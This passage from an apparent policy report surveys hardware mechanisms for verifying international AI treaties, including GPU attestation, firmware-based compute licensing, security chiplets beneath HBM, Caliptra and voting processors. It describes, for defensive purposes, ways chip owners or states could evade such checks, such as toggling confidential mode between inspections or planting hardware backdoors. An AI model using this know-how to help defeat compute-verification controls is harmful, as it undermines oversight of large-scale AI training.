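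Google Cloud says it has deployed Titan, Google's own root-of-trust chip, across its fleet to protect the boot process and the hardware platform. The most informative document on Google's own accelerators, the TPUs, is a review of Private AI Compute, a service that processes requests from phones on TPUs in Google's data centers. Ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the review, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results.

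In this system, the servers that handle a request on its way to and from the TPU run in protected areas of ordinary CPUs, which attest to their software. The phone encrypts the request with a public key that Google supplies, without checking the attestation itself, and Google's central task manager, Borg Prime, decides which servers may use the matching private key. The TPU platform is proprietary, and Anderson and colleagues conclude that users have to trust the company that makes the hardware. They consider the system strong against a rogue employee but note that Google as an organization could still expose the data. A treaty verifier would worry about that kind of organization acting with its government's support.

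Amazon's Nitro cards, which separate customers from one another, are also outside the accelerator, so evidence from a Nitro card would be about the server. Trainium, Amazon's accelerator, would need a protected key on its own chip to attest to itself, and the presence of a Nitro card doesn't show that it has one.

Graphcore, a British chipmaker, worked with Microsoft on a design that is documented much more fully. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes security extensions for Graphcore's accelerator, the IPU. The team built the extensions into a real chip, where they took up less than 1 percent of the area. The root of trust, however, is a separate chip on the circuit board. Vaswani and colleagues attribute this to implementation constraints and acknowledge that it exposes the prototype to physical attacks on the connection between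 the two chips. They recommend moving the root of trust onto the die in later generations.

The IPU design would suit a treaty better than Nvidia's in two ways. The root of trust generates its own secret at the end of manufacturing, because the designers assumed that an attacker might control the factory. The IPU's compiler also fixes the entire computation in advance, including every data transfer, so a fingerprint of the program identifies what the chip will do. On a GPU, host software still chooses the work after attestation. Vaswani and colleagues described their work as a prototype that needed significant development before production.

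### One attestation, from challenge to verdict

Suppose a company has rented an H100 and wants to check it before sending it a secret model. The steps below mainly follow Gu and colleagues, but the opening challenge comes from a developer's outline in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's forum.

1. A verification program in the company's confidential virtual machine generates a random number and includes it in a request to the GPU, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
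2. The program collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the two for its own keys, and the driver supplies three more, ending with Nvidia's root certificate. The program replaces that root with its own stored copy in case someone has tampered with the driver.
3. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks Nvidia's online revocation service whether the certificates are still good.
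4. The GPU sends its report, which contains 64 records with fingerprints of firmware and settings. The program checks the signature on it.
5. From the version numbers in the report, the program identifies the driver and boot firmware. It downloads the correct fingerprints for them from Nvidia's Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service and checks Nvidia's signature on these too.
6. It compares the two sets. A single mismatch means failure. If everything matches, the company can mark the GPU as ready and start work.

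The company can also have Nvidia do the comparison. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes a cloud service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), that receives the evidence, fetches the reference values and returns a signed result.

| Key | Who holds it | What a signature with it is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | Nvidia | The chip may run this code |
| Root and provisioning keys | Nvidia | This identity belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU |
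| Device identity key | The GPU, in fuses that Nvidia sets during manufacturing | This attestation key belongs to this GPU |
| Attestation key | The GPU, which derives it from a fused secret and its firmware's fingerprints | The GPU is running this firmware with these settings |
| Reference manifest key | Nvidia | These are the correct fingerprints |

Verification through another company can still involve Nvidia. Intel has a service that checks a CPU and GPU together, but it verifies only the CPU's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's NRAS.

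### What a treaty verifier would still not know

A successful check gives good evidence of which GPU responded, which firmware it was running, and how it was configured at that moment. The CPU's attestation adds a fingerprint of the software image in the virtual machine. A state that declared a particular job could therefore show that the job started in an approved environment. The GPU's report identifies its firmware but not the AI model it is training, so the image would have to accept only the declared program.

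The check reveals almost nothing about total use, because its records are fingerprints of components and contain no running count of operations or hours. The GPU has performance counters that could help, but Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that confidential mode disables them because they might reveal information about the customer's work. Nvidia offers a development mode that leaves the counters on, which brings back that risk. The privacy protection that would make a state willing to accept verification also removes some of the readings the verifier needs.

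Undeclared work is an even bigger gap, because the owner can switch confidential mode off. The setting is stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and a change takes effect at the next reset. With the mode off, the GPU works as an ordinary accelerator. An owner could pass a check on Monday, train a forbidden model with the mode off until Friday, then switch it back on and pass again. Resetting a GPU in confidential mode also destroys the session keys and wipes the protected memory. Cloud customers want this, but it removes traces that an inspector might have looked for.

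Commercial users have little reason to object to this, because a customer can take its work elsewhere if a cloud company refuses to attest. Nvidia therefore excludes denial of service from the threats that confidential computing addresses. But a treaty verifier can't go elsewhere, and a GPU that never responds may be the one doing the forbidden training. To show that no chip ran with the protected mode off, the parties would need a complete list of chips. They would also need firmware that made the mode permanent, or at least kept a signed record of every change to it.

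The product closest to continuous monitoring is Fleet Intelligence, a free service that Nvidia launched in 2026 for data-center operators. An open-source program on each server reports the GPUs' utilization, power and temperature, and NRAS checks the GPUs' integrity every day or on request. The GPU signs only the integrity evidence. The utilization figures come from software on the server, so an owner who controls the server could alter them. The integrity checks work on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it stressed that using it would be optional.

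These limits come mostly from the firmware and the service built around it. The GPU already has a protected identity, a processor that can sign reports, and control over what firmware runs. Nvidia might be able to add a signed usage total without designing new silicon, if the security processors can access reliable readings and store the count safely.

### Whether the verifier has to trust Nvidia

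The system Nvidia sells today requires its users to trust Nvidia. Whoever controls Nvidia's certificate keys could certify a piece of software as a genuine GPU, and whoever controls its firmware key could make a real GPU sign false reports. Nvidia could also make genuine chips fail verification by revoking their certificates, perhaps on orders from the US government. Nvidia states in its privacy notice that it collects IP addresses and the unique identities of the GPUs. If China used the service, this would give an American company a partial register of Chinese data centers.

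A verifier could reduce this dependence by storing its own copies of Nvidia's certificates and reference values and doing the comparison itself. Inspectors could also record each chip's public key when they first examined it, and later accept only those keys. That would make it hard to introduce imaginary GPUs later, but it would not expose dishonest firmware or a copy of the device key that someone had kept at the factory.

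Apple has faced a commercial version of this problem. In June 2026 it announced that it would run some new AI workloads on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centers, in addition to the workloads on its own servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions against a compromised supplier. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware involved, from which nobody can secretly remove entries. It also requires evidence from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors, for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google has also brought in DigiCert, an outside certificate company, to provide attestation separate from Google's own.

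A treaty could borrow both of Apple's ideas. The ledger resembles the chip registry that most verification proposals need. But the vendors Apple names, Nvidia, Intel and Google, are all American, so their independence from one another would not reassure China. DigiCert is American too, and a certificate company can confirm who signed a statement without knowing what is in the silicon. If the second root of trust came from a Chinese manufacturer, the result would be closer to a guarantee module or a security chiplet than to a block Nvidia put on its own die.

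### Licensing by firmware update

The cheapest way to use the existing blocks for enforcement is to change their firmware. The CNAS and RAND reports of January 2024 had outlined offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it has a current license from a regulator. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that could reach chips already sold. It operates as follows:

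1. After secure boot, the chip looks for a license in its memory.
2. It checks that the license names this particular chip, has a higher number than any license it has used before, and carries the regulator's signature.
3. If the license is valid, the chip permanently records the number and adds the license's allowance to a meter. Otherwise it refuses to compute.
4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another license.

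Counting clock cycles is crude, but every AI chip can do it. The firmware doesn't have to recognize what kind of work is running, so Petrie thought the task was probably simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia added to some gaming GPUs in 2021. He estimated three months for a proof of concept and six months for a more robust version, compared with two to four years for new hardware.

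Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is just under six days of work at two billion cycles per second. The chip needs a tamper-resistant place to record each license it has used, and Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny links on the chip that can change only once. He estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If every license used up one fuse, 100 fuses would last about 19 months, so a chip with a working life of five years would need licenses three times as large. But the owner could then keep computing for over two weeks after the regulator stopped issuing licenses. Alternatively, Petrie suggests, the chip could request new permission each time it starts, which requires no permanent record but more communication with the regulator.

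Licensing would give a verifier an upper limit on total use, which commercial attestation does not provide. At the same clock speed, an H100 performing 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second completes about a million per cycle, so one of Petrie's example licenses covers at most about 10²¹ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use at least 100,000 licenses. A regulator could refuse to issue that many, but if it issued them, it couldn't tell from the licenses alone whether the owner had used them for one forbidden run or for answering customers' questions.

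Petrie discusses several ways to cheat. An owner might save up licenses for later, so the regulator could require attestation that the chip had used its old licenses before issuing more. Someone might tamper with the meter, so the chip could compare several clocks and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagreed. A flaw in a signed firmware version is harder to deal with. Any chip last updated before the fix could keep running the flawed version indefinitely, because its stored minimum version number would still permit it.

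The scheme also depends on hardware that Nvidia has described only briefly. Petrie infers from a product brief that the H100 has the necessary firmware checks, rollback protection and secure storage. The brief attributes the firmware checks and rollback protection to the "CEC device", the name of the separate Microchip controller that Gu and colleagues found at the start of the boot chain. If the secure storage is also on that controller, a licensing record kept in it would be outside the GPU die, and an attacker with physical access could target the connection between the two chips.

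Owners would have little reason to install such an update voluntarily. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips, and using attestation to confirm that a chip can no longer return to its old firmware. A hidden stock of chips that never received the update would keep working without licenses.

For a treaty, the hardest problem is who controls firmware updates. Petrie proposes that several regulators could sign each license, so that none could authorize a chip alone. But the list of regulators whose signatures count is stored in the chip's firmware, which the vendor signs. Nvidia could release firmware with a different list, or with no license check, and the chip would accept it. To prevent this, the chip would have to require other parties' signatures on new firmware as well. If the code that accepts Nvidia's signature alone is fixed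 in the silicon, no update can add that requirement to chips already in service.

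## Design proposals between the two: a security chiplet in the accelerator's package

Nvidia's control over its own firmware is a problem for a treaty, but another company could make a security chiplet, a small separate die inside the accelerator's package. The chiplet could have its own keys and a published design. Other companies already make the memory stacks next to the main die in Nvidia's accelerators.

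### How a package comes together

A chiplet is a die designed to work with other dies in one package. *Chiplet Technology & Heterogeneous Integration* (Ramamurthy, 2021) distinguishes placing the dies side by side with dense wiring between them (2.5D) from stacking them (3D). In 2.5D assembly, the wiring often runs through an interposer, a thin slab of silicon underneath the dies.

HBM uses both methods. A memory maker stacks memory dies on a base die and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon. A packaging plant then attaches the stack and the accelerator die to an interposer, using tiny solder contacts called micro-bumps. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* ranks HBM among the most widely adopted uses of chiplets.

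The dies in a package can come from different factories and different generations of technology. Scheffler (2026) describes an open-source research processor with 73-square-millimeter computing chiplets made in a 12-nanometer process. They sit on an interposer that contains only wiring and is made in a much older 65-nanometer process. A guarantee chiplet could also use an older process than the accelerator beside it, so more countries could make one.

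Accelerator vendors rarely accept other companies' dies. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Architectures Becoming Much More Complex With Chiplets*, companies have developed most chiplets in-house, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the exception. Zero ASIC, a chiplet company, concluded in its 2025 review of the field that no open-access chiplets were for sale and no standard covered everything needed to combine them. An outsider therefore has the best chance of getting a die into the package through the memory.

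### Guaranteeable Memory

*Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing an open-source "guarantee chiplet" underneath each HBM stack, where it would directly observe the traffic between the memory and the accelerator. The chiplet could attest to snapshots of the memory's contents, the instructions sent to the GPU, and the correctness of a declared workload, which it would check by verifying random samples of the computations and data transfers. Petrie intends these guarantees to hold even if the accelerator die cannot be trusted.

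The third check would fit the recomputation method that Petrie and Aarne had described for a guarantee processor. For a matrix multiplication, it could work roughly as follows:

1. The software declares the operation and the memory addresses of its inputs and output.
2. The accelerator performs the multiplication and writes the result to HBM, past the chiplet.
3. The chiplet picks a few entries of the result at random.
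4. It reads the row and column behind each entry, recomputes the entry and compares the two values.

This order removes a weakness of a plug-in card. Someone who controls the path between a card and the accelerator could wait for the card's request and then compute only the requested values. A chiplet under the memory would select which values to check after the whole result had been stored, so faking the result would take about as much work as computing it. The chiplet would still have to finish the check before the accelerator overwrote the inputs, or keep copies of them.

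Two features of real accelerators complicate this. Accelerators usually have several HBM stacks and spread data across them, so the row and the column for one entry may be under different chiplets, which would have to exchange data. They also often run several operations in a row without writing the intermediate results to memory. A chiplet would then observe only the first inputs and the final output, and would have to repeat the whole chain.

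There is too much traffic to record all of it, so sampling is the only realistic approach. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Down Memory Lane With Custom HBM*, HBM4, the current generation, has an interface about 2,000 bits wide. At 6.4 gigabits per second on each line, a single stack carries about 1.6 terabytes per second, and Nvidia has pressed its suppliers for faster parts.

### Why an accelerator needs its memory

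An owner might try to escape the checks by not using the HBM, but even the fastest of an H100's other links has less than a third of the HBM's bandwidth. If the owner instead fetched data from other accelerators' HBM, it would pass through those accelerators' guarantee chiplets.

The memory on the accelerator die is fast but small. Even d-Matrix's Corsair, an accelerator built around such memory, has only 2 gigabytes of it per card (Bhoja, 2025). The weights of Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, take up 810 gigabytes, so holding them entirely in on-die memory would require 405 cards. Training needs several times more space than the weights alone.

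However, Corsair also shows that HBM is not the only option. Its designers built it for inference (running finished models) and supplemented its on-die memory with LPDDR, a cheaper type common in phones and laptops. In Tom's Hardware's *New 3D-stacked memory tech seeks to dethrone HBM in AI inference*, d-Matrix claims that its next generation will run inference ten times faster than HBM allows. Oxmiq Labs has proposed adding high-bandwidth flash to accelerators as a further tier of memory. ServeTheHome's *Oxmiq Labs HBF in AI Compute at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports speeds of up to about 3 terabytes per second, comparable to all the HBM on an H100. A treaty that relied on HBM would have to extend its checks to such memory or ban it from large clusters. The problem is less urgent for training, since these products target inference.

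Computing inside the memory could also bypass the chiplet. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found little or no programmable computing in HBM, but wrote that major memory makers were trying to add it. Semiconductor Engineering has since covered AMMA, a design by researchers from Nvidia, Samsung and three universities that replaces a GPU's computing dies with HBM stacks that do their own processing. If the processors were in the stack above the guarantee chiplet, their intermediate results would never pass through the chiplet.

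### Three places for the logic

The guarantee logic could go in places other than an additional die under the memory. Memory makers could build it into the base die that every HBM stack already has. A packaging company could put it in the interposer, or the accelerator vendor could leave space for a standalone security die next to the main one.

| Position | What it could observe | Who could make it | What the accelerator vendor would have to do |
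|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone security die | Management messages and status reports, plus any data the vendor routes through it | Almost any chip factory | Reserve space in the package and provide a link |
| HBM base die, or a chiplet beneath the stack | Every read and write to that stack | A memory maker, or a chip factory working for one | Accept modified memory |
| Interposer with its own logic | Traffic between dies, where the wiring passes through the logic | A chip factory that makes interposers | Redesign the package around it |

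The base die looks like the most practical of these. Petrie and Aarne favor HBM as a location partly because it is simpler than most accelerator components and easier to transfer between makes. The industry is also moving toward custom HBM, which lets the accelerator vendor choose some of the base die's functions. SemiWiki describes this as difficult for memory makers, because customers want more features while each custom part sells in smaller numbers. A guarantee function common to all customers would at least avoid the problem of smaller sales volumes.

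HBM supply is highly concentrated. I-Connect007's *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* names SK hynix, Samsung and Micron as Nvidia's HBM4 suppliers for 2026. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that mechanisms requiring new chips can use such bottlenecks to reach every new chip. But two of the three companies are South Korean and one is American, so a Chinese verifier would have some of the same doubts about them as about Nvidia. A separate chiplet under the stack would let another party make the security logic, but it would add one more die and two more sets of connections.

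Academic researchers have studied the interposer because it connects to every die in the package. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019), in *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust*, treat the chiplets as untrusted commodity parts and put the security logic in an interposer from a trusted source. They connected ARM components through such an interposer, analyzed it under several threat scenarios and carried the design through to a physical layout. Treating the chiplets as untrusted suits a treaty well, since the verifier doesn't trust the accelerator die either. However, their components were far simpler than an AI accelerator, and adding logic to a terabyte-per-second memory connection is harder than adding it between ordinary processor parts.

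### Authentication between dies

A guarantee chiplet must also verify what it is connected to. Otherwise a prover could attach it to a device that imitated an accelerator doing permitted work, while the real accelerator used ordinary memory. Imitating traffic at terabytes per second would be expensive, but the prover might need to do it for only part of the fleet.

Chip designers face a commercial version of this problem. When a package combines dies from several suppliers, a dishonest supplier or assembler can substitute a cloned or inferior part. In *AuthenTree*, Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025) object to the usual solution, a central security component, because it is a single point of failure and may expose sensitive data. In their scheme, several chiplets jointly authenticate a new one using multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets participants calculate a result together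 without revealing their inputs. None of these chiplets can read the new chiplet's raw identifying signature. They are organized as a tree so that the scheme can scale to large packages.

AuthenTree spreads trust over several chiplets and needs no dedicated security die. For a treaty, spreading trust this way helps only if rival states control different chiplets. If one vendor supplied them all, its government could still try to compromise the whole group. The scheme also confirms which parts are present without checking what they compute.

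The main industry standard for connecting chiplets is Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), which first appeared in March 2022. Das Sharma's *Updates on UCIe Technology* (2024) notes that the UCIe Consortium has a working group for management and security. The consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023), presented at a conference, showed a management unit on the die that handled secure boot and authenticated the chiplet's firmware. The unit used SPDM, a standard set of messages with which a device proves its identity and reports its firmware.

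UCIe 2.0, released in August 2024, extended management to the whole package. According to Das Sharma's *UCIe 2.0 Specification*, one component, the management director, discovers and configures the chiplets and acts as the management system's root of trust. The director can download firmware, collect telemetry, retrieve logs and run tests on chiplets from different vendors. An outside party's security die could take this role and have a standard way to query every other die.

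That would give it much less information than Petrie's chiplet would have. A dedicated eight-lane management link carries 256 gigabits per second in each direction, about 1 percent of the traffic between an H100 and its HBM. A minimal link carries only 800 megabits per second. The director could collect status reports and counter readings, but it would depend on the other dies to report accurately. Management is also optional in version 2.0, so a package can follow the standard without any of these functions.

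UCIe 4.0, which the consortium announced on November 12, 2026, comes closer to what a treaty would need. *UCIe 4.0 Standardizes Memory Connectivity* (Wong, 2026) lists secure chiplet management and a feature called Trusted Reporting of Chiplet State among its topics. The new version also adds memory to the standard. *On-Package Memory with Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe)* (Das Sharma, Choudhary et al., 2025) had already proposed connecting existing HBM to the processor through a separate logic die with a UCIe link. That die would sit in nearly the same place as Petrie's guarantee chiplet. If vendors adopt this arrangement for performance, a treaty could require them to add checking logic to a die that the package already needs.

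### How well the middle placement holds up

Removing a guarantee chiplet is much harder than unplugging a card or replacing a network controller. An attacker would have to lift off a memory stack, separate thousands of microscopic contacts and attach ordinary memory without breaking the accelerator, then repeat this across a large fleet. Petrie counts this arrangement as built-in physical protection. Das Sharma notes that engineers have difficulty debugging inside a package because they can't plug in a logic analyzer, and this would also slow down an attacker. Petrie and Aarne still think a larger enclosure may be necessary to keep tools away from the chip's surface.

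Denser connections would make separation harder again. The 3D version of UCIe reduces the spacing between contacts from 9 micrometers to 1 or less, with almost no gap between the dies. But both dies must then have the same spacing, so a guarantee chiplet made for one accelerator might not fit another. The chiplet would then lose some of the portability that makes HBM attractive.

The links between dies make a chiplet weaker than on-die logic, whose signals never leave the chip. The standard's debugging features can also carry internal signals out to the package's pins, so a prover who gained control of those features could read or disturb the guarantee logic. The vendor could also include a connection that bypasses the chiplet. According to Siemens' *Verifying your 2.5/3D IC device assembly level netlist* (2026), packages with many chiplets and HBM stacks often have more than a million pins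 in total, which makes even accidental wiring mistakes hard to find.

A separate chiplet also leaves a gap in the supply chain that on-die logic avoids. Finished accelerator dies have no guarantee logic until they are packaged, so someone could divert them to another packaging plant and combine them with ordinary HBM. A verifier would have to count dies from the chip factory to the packaging line.

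Separate manufacture makes the chiplet easier to audit, as it does for a guarantee module, but a fully open chiplet is still some way off. Scheffler, Benz and colleagues have built an open two-chiplet processor in silicon, but their paper, *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025), lists design software, the factories' process data and the physical interfaces between dies as areas still to be opened. The interfaces matter most because a chiplet between memory and accelerator consists largely of them. On their processor, the HBM interface takes up 25 percent of each chiplet and the link between dies another 11 percent.

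These designs need the cooperation of the accelerator vendor, or at least its packaging company. A faulty guarantee chiplet could ruin an expensive package, and standard test probes can't reach micro-bumps, so a vendor would want convincing evidence that the chiplet was reliable. Testing the chiplet together with its memory stack before attaching either to the accelerator would reduce the loss from a faulty one. The vendor would also have to accept any delay the chiplet added to memory traffic.

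Nobody can add a chiplet to a finished package in the field, so this design cannot be used on accelerators already in service. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verification through features built into chips may require replacing insecure chips, and the same would apply to security chiplets.

No accelerator vendor appears to have announced a product with a guarantee chiplet. Petrie and Aarne described a standalone chiplet in April 2025 as an option for future accelerators, and *Guaranteeable Memory* is also a proposal. A vendor may already keep its ordinary security functions on a separate die in the package, but vendors publish too little about their layouts to confirm this or rule it out.

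## What outside auditors can inspect in each placement

An auditor from a distrustful state has to check four things before relying on security logic: that the logic in the design files does what the treaty requires, that the manufactured chip matches those files, that the firmware matches its published source code, and that the connections between the security logic and its surroundings carry genuine signals. The table compares the scope of these checks, and its last column assumes that the vendor has published the design of the on-die block.

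| What the auditor examines | Guarantee module | Security chiplet | On-die security block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design files | The whole module | The chiplet, although factory data and the interfaces between dies are often secret | The block, but not the secret design of the chip around it |
| Firmware | The guarantee processor's code | The chiplet's code | The block's code, plus the vendor firmware that supplies its inputs |
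| Silicon | Sampled modules | Chiplets sampled before packaging | Whole accelerators, with the vendor's trade secrets inside |
| Connections | Ports to the accelerator, and any route around the module | Contacts with the memory and the accelerator die | Internal wiring for clocks, memory, keys and debugging |

### How much there is to check

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that vendors can build into their own chips, illustrates how small security logic can be. The *Caliptra Integration Specification*, from the CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware consortium that hosts the project, lists an area of about 0.49 square millimeters in an advanced 2025 process, excluding the permanent boot memory. Working memory takes up about two-thirds of that area. The block contains 1.56 million cells, the small standard circuits from which designers assemble a chip. The CHIPS Alliance's general specification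 for Caliptra 2.0 (2025) gives a smaller area of about a quarter of a square millimeter.

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on an 814-square-millimeter die. Even at the larger figure, Caliptra would cover less than 0.1% of a die that size.

Large chips also contain blocks that the vendor bought from other companies, any of which could be malicious. *ATLAS* (2026), which describes an automated method for finding security weaknesses, concludes that people can no longer assess such chips by hand. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) reports that the usual verification methods still take much skilled labor. Both use language models to automate parts of the job. That could make it practical to check a whole accelerator, but the vendor would still have to hand over the design files.

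Nvidia may already have done some of this checking itself. Petrie and Aarne write that the security logic on its control processors appears to be formally verified, meaning someone has proved mathematically that it meets a specification. A foreign auditor without the source code and the specification can't repeat the proof.

### Caliptra, an open block inside closed chips

Caliptra is the strongest case for putting auditable logic on the die. Its hardware code and firmware are open source. Microsoft reports that it established the project with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022. Outside reviewers have also examined Caliptra, including NCC Group (2023), which set out to check that nobody could drop a measurement from its records without detection.

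Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in the chips they design for their own clouds, and AMD has done the same for its server chips. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) expected the first chips with Caliptra to reach the market in 2026. Axiado has built it into a separate control chip, which it has demonstrated with AMD server processors. Nvidia helps run the project, but that doesn't show that any Nvidia accelerator contains the block. Its customers may push Nvidia to include it, since SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in all the computing, networking and storage-controller chips they buy for their data centers.

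According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), any company can contribute code, but a committee of the four founding companies decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. All four are American, so a Chinese chipmaker could adopt the design but would have no vote on those questions.

When a chip starts, the vendor's circuits pass secret values from the chip's fuses to Caliptra, which derives its keys from them and checks its own firmware. The rest of the chip then sends Caliptra fingerprints of the code and settings it is loading. Caliptra stores these and signs them on request. Its processor is otherwise idle, so it doesn't observe the accelerator's work. A treaty version would need additional logic connected to counters or data paths in the closed part of the chip.

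Even the existing reports depend on parts that the vendor designs and keeps secret:

| Part around Caliptra | What the vendor has to ensure | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Debug access | The chip tells Caliptra when debugging begins, so that Caliptra can erase its secrets | Someone could debug the chip while its reports looked normal |
| Clock | The signal comes from an oscillator on the die, with protection against glitches | A badly timed pulse could make Caliptra skip a check |
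| Memory | Caliptra's working memory, which the vendor supplies, returns correct data | Altered data could change what Caliptra does |
| Identity fuses | The secret seed comes directly from the fuses, and no debug path can replace it | A chip could take on a false identity |
| Vendor firmware | Caliptra receives a fingerprint of every piece of changeable code | Unreported code could run behind a clean report |

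For most of these requirements, the integration specification accepts a vendor's "statement of conformance" as proof. A few, such as blocking debug tools from reading the fuses, must be tested on finished silicon. A cloud company that buys millions of chips can put such a statement into a contract and sue if it is false, but a rival state would have only the vendor's word.

Even an honest vendor's finished circuit will differ from Caliptra's published code. Each vendor has to replace some of Caliptra's generic components with cells from its factory's library and prevent its design software from deleting duplicate circuits that look redundant but protect against fault attacks. The general specification leaves factory components, physical countermeasures and setup after manufacturing to the vendor. To confirm that the differences are harmless, an auditor would need the final layout and the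 factory's cell library, which are normally confidential.

Axiado's chip places Caliptra, which is open, beside the company's own closed Secure Vault, which handles updates and recovery. Caliptra measures the Vault's firmware. A verifier can use the measurement to tell whether the firmware has changed, but not what the firmware does.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes embedding many security blocks in the accelerator, each checking for a valid license, so that an attacker can't defeat the mechanism by disabling one. The blocks use standard circuit components, but an auditor would have to confirm that every block controlled the circuits around it, and the vendor would have to reveal much more of the accelerator's layout than with a single self-contained block.

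### A module that inspectors can take apart

Because the design of a guarantee processor can be public, inspectors could buy modules or pick them at random from a shipment, then remove the chip's layers one at a time and compare them with the published design.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests similar checks for security features on the accelerator itself. International inspectors would evaluate the designs and test a few randomly selected chips, possibly many times during development. But taking an accelerator apart could expose its computing circuits as well as its security block. A vendor might let a neutral laboratory do this under strict rules, but would be much less likely to allow it in a country with a competing chip industry.

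Random sampling, as in Shavit's chip inspections, works well if someone has altered only part of a production run. Ansari considers it a more serious threat that a state could plant a backdoor during design, manufacturing or packaging that spreads through the entire run. Every sample would then contain the backdoor, but auditors would have difficulty recognizing it.

Google and partners launched OpenTitan, an open security chip, in 2019. Machine Herald (2026), citing Google's Open Source Blog, reported that Nuvoton manufactures it and that it now ships in two Dell Chromebooks. Its developers have also adapted the separate chip into a version that can be built into larger chips. The OpenTitan datasheet for this version lists the circuits that would control debug access from the surrounding chip as still in development. lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust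 for area-constrained SoCs* (2026) announced a smaller integrated version for wearables and similar devices. The same open code can therefore go into a separate module or onto a die, but on a die the auditor also has to contend with the large, secret chip around it.

The other example is the Baochip-1x, from hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang. *Baochip-1x* (Posch, 2026) describes it as a mostly open security chip with one 350-megahertz processor core, 2 megabytes of working memory and 4 megabytes of permanent storage. The storage size limits how much built-in software an auditor has to read.

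Owners can also look inside the Baochip-1x without destroying it, because silicon is transparent to infrared light. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) photographed chips through the back with lightly modified digital cameras. The pictures can't resolve individual transistors, but they show larger structures. Huang explains on the bunniestudios blog that even the smallest memory blocks are far larger than the finest detail the camera can resolve, so an inspector can count them and rule out hidden ones, which malicious code could use to survive a check of all the known memory. Huang combines the pictures with self-tests, which cover the finer details. The pictures rule out extra circuits large enough to fake the test results.

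A guarantee processor would probably be harder to audit than either chip. The one Petrie and Aarne would like to put beside an H100 would be nearly 30,000 times as fast as the Baochip-1x, assuming the Baochip-1x performs one operation per cycle. The extra arithmetic circuits needed for that speed would make the design larger, although they could be mostly repeated units.

The connections are a separate module's main weakness in an audit, because auditors must also examine the ports and every other route into the accelerator. The Caliptra specification points out that a skilled attacker with physical access can get around a separate root of trust by placing a device on its link to the chip, which is much harder with on-die logic.

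### FPGAs and voting processors

Petrie and Aarne also suggest, as a safeguard, running some or all of a module's guarantee logic on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacturing. Auditors can read the configuration, and the chip's repetitive structure makes irregularities easier to spot. The user can also switch between configurations that do the same job. A factory trying to plant a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit, would then have trouble predicting where the keys or the signature check would be.

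However, an FPGA also has fixed parts, including the circuits that load the configuration, and a Trojan in those wouldn't depend on the user's choice. Anyone who could replace the configuration could also replace the guarantee logic. FPGAs are also expensive. Huang built an earlier device, Precursor, around an FPGA so that its owner could verify it. bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* attributes Precursor's high price to the FPGA, and adds that a dedicated chip would be cheaper but would give owners no reason to trust it. Huang developed infrared inspection to solve that problem.

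The second safeguard is majority voting among three processors from different manufacturers. Aarne and Petrie also describe a version with two processors, one from each of two rival blocs, in which the device locks down if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could falsify a report alone, but either could shut down the other's accelerators by making its own processor produce a different output. Adding a third processor prevents this, if the blocs can agree on who should make it.

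Voting protects the reports better than it protects secrets. If each of the three manufacturers independently has a 10 percent chance of having planted a backdoor, the chance of at least two backdoors, enough for a false majority, is 2.8 percent. The chance of at least one is 27 percent, and one may be enough to leak a secret model if that processor can read the accelerator's data and has a way to send it out. Each processor would also need its own signing key or a share of a joint one, since a processor with the whole joint key could sign false reports without a vote.

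The manufacturers may not be independent either. They could share a factory, a packaging plant or a government. NIST, the US standards agency, devoted a separate study to cooperation between attackers at different points in the supply chain, *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025). Voting also wouldn't catch a mistake in the shared program, which would produce the same wrong answer three times. Aarne and Petrie note that both blocs would have to trust the enclosure protecting the mechanism that compares the answers. They think owners could accept the extra cost if it raised the security overhead from, say, 5 to 10 percent.

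### Flaws planted by a participating state

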